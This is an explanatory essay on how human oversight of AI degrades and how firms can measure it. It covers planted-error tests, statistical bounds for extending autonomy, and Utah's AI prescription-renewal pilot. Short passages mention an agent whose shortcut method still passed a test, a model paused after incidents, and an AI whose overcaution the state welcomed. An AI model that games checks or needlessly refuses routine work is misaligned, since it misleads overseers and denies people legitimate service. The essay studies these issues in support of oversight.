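*Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes a similar prediction from Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security. He expects people who repeatedly approve agents' actions to do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. This is an opinion, and Hembree points out that Amazon sells services that customers could use more widely without human approvals.

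Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to reminders from a medical records system. With each additional reminder during a visit, acceptance fell by about 30%. It also fell as more of the reminders were repeats, but the clinicians' workload had no clear effect of its own. The study was observational, so other differences between visits may explain part of these results. If refund reviewers behave similarly, removing repeated and trivial questions would help them more than a lighter workload would.

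Some reviewers have too little time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave 12 experienced graders 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by re-marking every answer themselves, and later said this was neither achievable nor efficient. Bainbridge described the same habit in 1983. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

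Overload can look like progress in a firm's records. If the number of large requests doubles and the refund desk hires nobody, its four reviewers have eight minutes for each request instead of 16, and the firm records twice as many completed reviews.

### Losing the skill to judge

Bainbridge also argued that people lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may no longer have the skill to run it. Yet the operator usually has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run the process by hand, and that their successors wouldn't have that experience. A refund desk has the same problem once it hires reviewers who have never decided a request without AI.

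*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) started a dispute about whether this is already happening to doctors. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that, in late 2021, introduced software to highlight possible growths. Doctors then used the software for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done without it in the three months after.

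| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found a precancerous growth |
|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the introduction, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the introduction, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suggested that regular use of AI had made the doctors less focused and less motivated when they worked without it.

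Critics objected that a before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the doctors may have been more hurried or tired in the second, when the centres carried out 1,382 examinations, up from 795.

The last row of the table is also ambiguous. Detection with AI was lower than unaided detection had been before, although the difference could be due to chance. If healthier patients or hurried examinations lowered detection everywhere, the doctors may have lost no skill. But the figures would be the same if the doctors had become less skilled and the software made up for only half of the loss.

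Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have kept the skill but looked less carefully because they had become used to the AI's help. That would be no better for patients, but the remedy would differ, because a few weeks without AI might restore careful looking, while a lost skill would need retraining. A trial could separate these explanations by randomly assigning some doctors to work with AI for months, then testing all the doctors without it more than once.

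### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) combines these mechanisms to argue that using agents makes people worse at overseeing them. The user has to pursue her own goal while also judging plans and actions that appear faster than she can read them. She falls back on quick signs of quality, such as fluent writing, citations, or code that passes its tests. As a result, she gets less practice at looking for evidence and questioning claims, which she needs to do to judge the agent's work.

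Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make the next errors harder to notice. They present this as a risk and don't demonstrate it in a working agent. A developer could weaken the loop by training only on approvals that agree with a careful audit.

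Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Their reply is that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but add that explanations can be wrong or lead the user to settle on an opinion too early, and that no interface can prevent fatigue in a long session.

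The evidence supports parts of this argument better than it supports the slogan that "oversight degrades the overseer". Much of the cited research on declining skills concerns people who let AI do their work, such as essay writers whose brain activity showed weaker connections while they used a language model. Overseers whose job makes them work through the evidence in each case may keep their skills. The argument is strongest for reviewers who only read the AI's summary and click.

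### When a wrong method gives the right answer

An alert and skilled reviewer can still miss an error that her screen doesn't show. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group.

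Instead, the agent used one fly's data to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the test's permitted margin and passed. The team discovered the mistake only when it examined how the agent had reached the answer.

Another task was to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. Some programming languages number the frames of a video from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. The code still runs and the graph still looks plausible. The lead researcher's quick check was to see whether the left and right legs alternated, as they should when a fly walks. That would show if the agent had plotted the wrong thing, but not if the labels were one frame late.

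Reading the full record isn't always practical. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 29 minutes to read them.

Passi and Singh conclude that oversight requires knowing the system's limits and being able to observe what it does, control it, and intervene in time. In the systems they observed, developers tended to provide ways to intervene, such as a pause button, but to neglect knowledge and observation. The fly example shows that checking answers can let a faulty method through, though the fieldwork can't show how common such failures are, because it comes from a laboratory that was looking for them. At the refund desk, a reviewer should see which evidence the AI relied on, because an AI that accepts a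 genuine claim for a poor reason will accept false ones for the same reason.

### Signs in the records

A firm can look for declining review in data it already has, though each sign may have an innocent cause.

| Sign | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|
| Reviews become shorter | Reviewers have learned the work, or the cases have become simpler |
| Reviewers overrule the AI less often | The AI makes fewer errors |
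| Two reviewers of the same cases find different errors | The policy is unclear about what counts as an error |
| Reviewers don't ask for more evidence when more is at stake | The record already contains what they need |

Very short reviews are the easiest to interpret. If the file for a large refund contains 1,500 words, reading it takes about six minutes, so a reviewer who approves it after one minute can't have read it all. A long review is harder to interpret, since she may have left the file open while doing something else.

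The rate at which reviewers overrule the AI shows how well they catch errors only if the AI's error rate is also known. Suppose a careful audit finds that the AI is wrong on 5% of large requests, while reviewers correctly change 1% of all large requests. They are then catching 1 ÷ 5, or 20%, of the errors. Without the audit, a fall in corrections from 3.5% to 1% could mean that reviewers had gone from catching 70% of errors to catching 20%, or that they were still catching about 70% and the AI's error rate had fallen from 5% to 1.4%.

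Agreement between reviewers can be misleading too, because two people who approve everything always agree. The shop should instead measure what share of the errors found by at least one reviewer were found by both. If each reviewer independently catches 70% of errors, at least one finds 91% and both find 49%, so the overlap is 54%. If each catches 20%, the overlap is only 11%. But the overlap will be 100% if the reviewers find the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones, however many hard ones there are.

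### Planting errors

The most direct test is to place known errors among the ordinary cases and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 70 of 100, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) = 0.09

so the true rate is probably between 61% and 79%. Had they caught 20, the range would be about 12% to 28%. A hundred planted errors are therefore plenty to distinguish good review from very poor review. To detect a smaller decline, from 70% to 60%, the shop would need about 350 in each round of testing.

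With 25 planted errors, the margin of error is 18 points. If four reviewers see 25 each, the shop can estimate the team's catch rate but shouldn't rank the reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss is a poor reason for any of these, because a reviewer who catches 70% of errors misses three in ten.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the test will overstate the catch rate. The shop can reuse mistakes from past audits, including cases where the answer looked right but the AI had misread the evidence. It must also make sure that no payment goes out if a reviewer misses a planted error.

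Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting two errors a day shouldn't have much effect, since it would raise the share of wrong decisions among large requests only from 5% to about 7%, and it would give the shop 100 results in 50 days. Planting ten a day would raise the share to about 14%, which might make reviewers unusually suspicious, so that the results overstate how well they normally catch errors.

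Such tests are also a form of surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the data to judge individual performance, and that a measure stops being reliable once people work to meet it. Reviewers who know that their time per case counts will keep files open longer. The shop can reduce both problems by telling reviewers that it plants errors and by reporting only team results.

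### What a decline costs the refund desk

Suppose the catch rate for large requests falls from 70% to 20%.

| Per day | Catch rate 70% | Catch rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected | 3.5 | 1 |
| Wrong decisions let through | 1.5 | 4 |
| Loss from wrong decisions let through | $3,000 | $8,000 |
| Cost of reviews | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Saving from review, after its cost | $6,000 | $1,000 |
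| Decisions approved without change | 96.5% | 99% |

The decline costs the shop and its customers $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year, while the approval rate rises by only 2.5 points. A manager might even take the rise as evidence that the AI has improved.

Review would still have a net benefit at a catch rate of 20%, so you can't detect the decline from the cost rule while its result stays positive. But reviewers would cancel the remaining benefit if they wrongly reversed just over 0.5% of the AI's correct decisions.

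### Remedies and their evidence

Some evidence supports asking people fewer questions, including Ancker and colleagues' results. Anthropic also reports that its classifier matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Among business customers, users who adopted the classifier produced about 25% more pull requests, though they chose to switch and may have been busier anyway. However, something else still has to catch what people no longer see, and the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands.

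Researchers have also tested ways of making people think before they accept the AI's answer, with mixed results. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several designs, including one in which people decided first and then saw the AI's advice. Together, the designs reduced how often people followed wrong advice, compared with showing an explanation alone, but people rated the most effective designs worst. In the *From Tool to Teammate* trial, doctors who gave their own diagnosis first scored no higher than those who saw the AI's first. Deciding first also takes longer, and it doesn't stop a reviewer from double-counting evidence that she and the AI both used. The shop could require reviewers to decide first on a random fifth of large requests and compare the catch rates.

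Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that share long jobs among several people, but they don't test any of these. The refund desk could test a limit on cases by giving each reviewer only 20 large requests on randomly chosen days, instead of the 26 they have time for, and planting errors on both kinds of day. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend training people to notice when their attention is slipping. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training doesn't prevent automation bias, which is a reason to test such a course before relying on it.

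Another proposal is regular practice without AI. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. A refund reviewer could decide two large requests a day without seeing the AI's answer. This would take 30 of her 400 minutes and show the shop how well she performs alone.

Interfaces might help, but neither of the two studies of oversight interfaces measured how many errors reviewers caught. Participants in the workshops with graders sketched screens on paper that grouped unusual answers, showed how certain the AI was about each type of exercise, and reminded people to take breaks. Two of the four groups left out the button for accepting an individual answer, so that people wouldn't feel obliged to mark everything again. This would save time, but marks would stand unless the grader objected, which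 would move her from in the loop to on the loop.

In their three-month study of tutors who oversaw a learning assistant, Faas and colleagues tested six changes in real work for about three weeks. The tutors liked a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones, and most felt more competent afterwards. But the tutors remained unsure whether their feedback made any difference, and the researchers had used it to change the assistant only once.

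The filter could weaken oversight, because tutors used it to find the most stimulating conversations, and dull ones may contain just as many errors. A firm that adopts such a filter should still assign reviewers some cases at random.

The tutors also contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves, about what counted as a good answer. Faas and colleagues conclude that somebody with authority has to decide how the assistant should behave, because an interface can only display a standard that already exists. Until the refund desk's managers decide how late or doubtful claims should be handled, they can't tell whether a reviewer of such a claim missed an error or just disagreed, so a planted-error test has to leave those claims out.

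## Extend or withdraw autonomy on evidence

Once the refund desk has measured how many errors its reviewers catch, it can use their findings to decide whether they still need to review every case. A cautious firm extends autonomy in four steps, and a task can stay at any step permanently.

| Step | Evidence needed to start it | Who decides | What sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI runs beside people, without effect | Good results on past cases | The team that runs the desk | Nothing, since the AI has no effect yet |
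| A person approves every case | The AI does well on cases that people decided without seeing its answers | The manager who answers for the losses | A serious error that got past the reviewers, or a falling catch rate |
| The AI acts, and people check a sample | Enough clean audits to show that serious errors are rare | The same manager, advised by an auditor who didn't build the system | More errors in the sample than a limit fixed in advance |
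| The AI acts alone within set limits | The same result over several months, and a tested way to stop the system | Senior managers, and a regulator where the law requires it | Any serious error, a breached limit or a new model |

The first step gives the cleanest evidence, because automation bias can't affect clerks who haven't seen the AI's answer.

The evidence needed to extend autonomy depends on how much harm an error would do and whether anyone can undo it. At the refund desk, large requests should stay at the second step because the AI's error rate on them is 5%, far above the roughly 0.7% at which a review breaks even.

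### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose auditors check n independent cases and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so the auditors can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

| Clean cases | Upper bound on the rate | Time to collect them at 100 large requests a day | Cost at $10 a review |
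|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 3 days | $3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 days | $30,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 300 days | $300,000 |

One serious error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. The shop should define "serious" before it starts, or it will be tempted to reclassify the errors it finds.

A system that only just meets the standard, with a true rate of exactly 0.1%, has only a 5% chance of getting the 3,000 clean cases this test requires. Even a system ten times better fails about a quarter of the time. A firm that insists on this much evidence will therefore sometimes hold back a system that was good enough.

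The formula also holds only if auditors notice every serious error. After 3,000 clean cases, the bound is 0.14% if auditors catch 70% of the errors planted to test them, and 0.5% if they catch 20%.

### When the count misleads

The bound applies only to cases like the audited ones. Three thousand clean clothing claims are weak evidence about furniture.

Errors that share a cause distort the calculation more. In the earlier example, an AI gets every request wrong on one day in fifty. If the bad days come at random, a shop that audits 100 requests a day for 30 days has a 55% chance (0.98^30) of seeing no bad days, and would then conclude that the error rate is below 0.1%. But the shop has observed 30 independent days, not 3,000 independent requests. It would need about 150 clean days to show that bad days are rarer than one in fifty.

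A new model starts with no record, even if the supplier keeps the old name. Running past cases through it takes little effort and will expose some new faults, but only in the kinds of case the shop has already seen. Repeated testing after repairs can also pass a system that is still faulty. Suppose the true error rate is 1%, and after each failed fix the shop starts a new count towards 300 cases in a row without an error. Each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, so ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one pass.

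Counting clean cases can't rule out very rare disasters. The refund desk needs the payment cap because showing that a bankrupting mistake happens less than once in 100 million requests would take 300 million clean cases, or 82 years at 10,000 a day.

The shop can use the same arithmetic to decide when to withdraw the AI's autonomy. Its random audit of unflagged requests finds about 5 errors in a normal week and about 16 in a week with the fraud described earlier. If the shop withdraws autonomy whenever a week's audit finds 11 or more errors, it will do so needlessly about once a year and have about a 90% chance of reacting to the fraud in the first week.

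### Prescription renewals in Utah

In 2026 Utah began testing similar steps on patients. Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions a clinician has already written. State rules would normally forbid this, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, suspends their enforcement for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

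The agreement lists 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. The AI can renew them for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start or change a treatment, or prescribe controlled substances. Patients prove their identity, photograph the label or bottle, and answer questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. The system compares the photo with pharmacy records. It must pass the case to a doctor if the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, the information conflicts, or the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

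| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Upper bound if they found no serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | 1.2% |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | 0.24% over both phases |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number of renewals |

Fortune (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describe the first phase as 250 renewals for each class of drug, but the agreement requires only 250 patients in total, across nine classes. If patients were spread evenly and each renewed one drug, doctors would check about 28 renewals per class. Finding no serious errors among them would establish only that the rate of such errors in that class was below 11%. That is weak evidence for a class such as blood thinners, where a mistake can cause serious bleeding.

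The agreement lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for them and no result that would return the system to an earlier phase. For a similar pilot by the company Legion, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. A system could pass the first test with four disagreements, which would still be compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 3.7%.

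Both the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates the industry must sign any exemption, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Under the Doctronic agreement, either the office or the company can end the pilot at any time, for any reason. The state's Medical Licensing Board only gives advice.

### What the first results show

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cautions that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own doctors made the judgements. The table shows the percentages as counts per 1,000 requests.

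| AI's decision | Doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Pass to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
| Pass to a doctor | Thought it overcautious | 87 |

The first doctor therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, well below the threshold Legion has to meet. A second doctor reviewed the disputed ones, and at least one of the two doctors judged the renewal appropriate in 97% of all cases. That figure is biased in the AI's favor, because the second review could only turn disagreements into agreements. A fairer check would also give a second doctor some of the renewals that the first had approved.

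If the proportions held in the third phase, doctors would handle the 280 requests that the AI passed on and check 36 to 72 of its renewals. They would still see about a third of all requests, mostly escalations. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. That would save doctors work, but they would not have checked the tuned system, so the count should start again. The state is not pressing for that change. Its AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, in a comment quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

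About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence of benefits yet. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Board, adds that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That comparison is useful, but two doctors can agree because both lack the same fact. The reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem the AI never asked about.

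### The doctors' objections

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment and that, without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce refused a day later, saying that a doctor still reviewed every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

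The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) answers the board's medical argument by comparing the AI with ordinary practice. Doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills from dispensing records alone. Patients who go without their medicine are also harmed. But the memorandum concedes that there is limited data on how carefully doctors check renewals, and that missing medical records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

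The board describes what a renewal should involve, and the office describes what it often does involve, so both could be right. The state could find out whether patients are safer with the AI by randomly assigning requests to the AI or to ordinary renewal and comparing the patients' outcomes.

The memorandum also relies on the drug list to keep the risk low, since the list supposedly leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes metformin, and the memorandum mentions kidney tests as relevant to that drug. The memorandum also recommends removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and requiring current laboratory results for three drugs that prevent clots. Careful people had reviewed the list before launch, so these changes support the board's view that the state should have consulted the board earlier.

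The American College of Physicians (2026) objected in June that agreement rates alone don't establish safety. It wants independent evidence on whether the system misses important problems, and it warns of automation bias among the doctors who review its output. Both points are sound, and planted errors would directly test for that bias. The state has since started an outside evaluation.

The pilot has moved slowly. Fortune reported that its founders had expected up to tens of thousands of patients in the first year. But Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that a doctor still had to approve every renewal. By November the state had dropped two drugs from the list but kept the programme, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

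Utah's newer pilot with the company Nolla Health requires less evidence. Doctors approve acne prescriptions for the first 100 patients, review the next 400 weekly after the AI has sent them, and then check at least 10% a month. A hundred cases without a serious error show only that such errors occur in fewer than 3% of cases. But the AI can prescribe only eight creams and gels, whose most common side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so weaker evidence of safety is easier to accept. This time a doctor chosen by the Medical Board oversees the reviews.

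### How users extend autonomy by themselves

Most people who use AI agents don't follow such a plan. Anthropic's February 2026 paper *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* drew on usage records from its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action (in the loop) to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong (on the loop).

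Interruptions may have risen partly because people who have turned approvals off can no longer stop a bad action by refusing it, so they have to interrupt. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group.

The records show how much autonomy people give, but not whether the agent's performance justifies it. A user with 750 sessions and no disaster can be fairly confident that disasters happen in fewer than 0.4% of her sessions, provided she would have noticed one and neither her work nor the model has changed. Anthropic replaces its models several times a year, so the model probably has changed.

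### Taking autonomy away

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that, after incidents, it had paused internal use of a model that works on long tasks and later restored limited access with monitoring. Pausing first was sensible because an incident shows that the earlier evidence was incomplete, and investigators need time to find out what was missing.

Restoring access in a limited form also makes sense, but the monitoring is now part of the system, so the company has to measure how many bad actions it catches. A clean record under limited access is weak evidence about wider access, where more people will give the model more varied tasks. A company that pauses its own model also loses the work the model was doing, which gives it a reason to resume early. Written conditions for resuming, agreed before any incident, would make that pressure easier to resist.

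Withdrawing autonomy also requires enough people to take the work back. If the refund desk employs 11 reviewers and its AI starts making serious errors, a return to full review would require at least 78 reviewers. The 11 could examine only about 14% of each day's requests, and the queue would grow by thousands a day. The shop could instead withdraw autonomy only from the affected kind of claim, lower the payment cap, and hold the remaining payments until someone finds the fault. It should rehearse this fallback before it lets its reviewers go.
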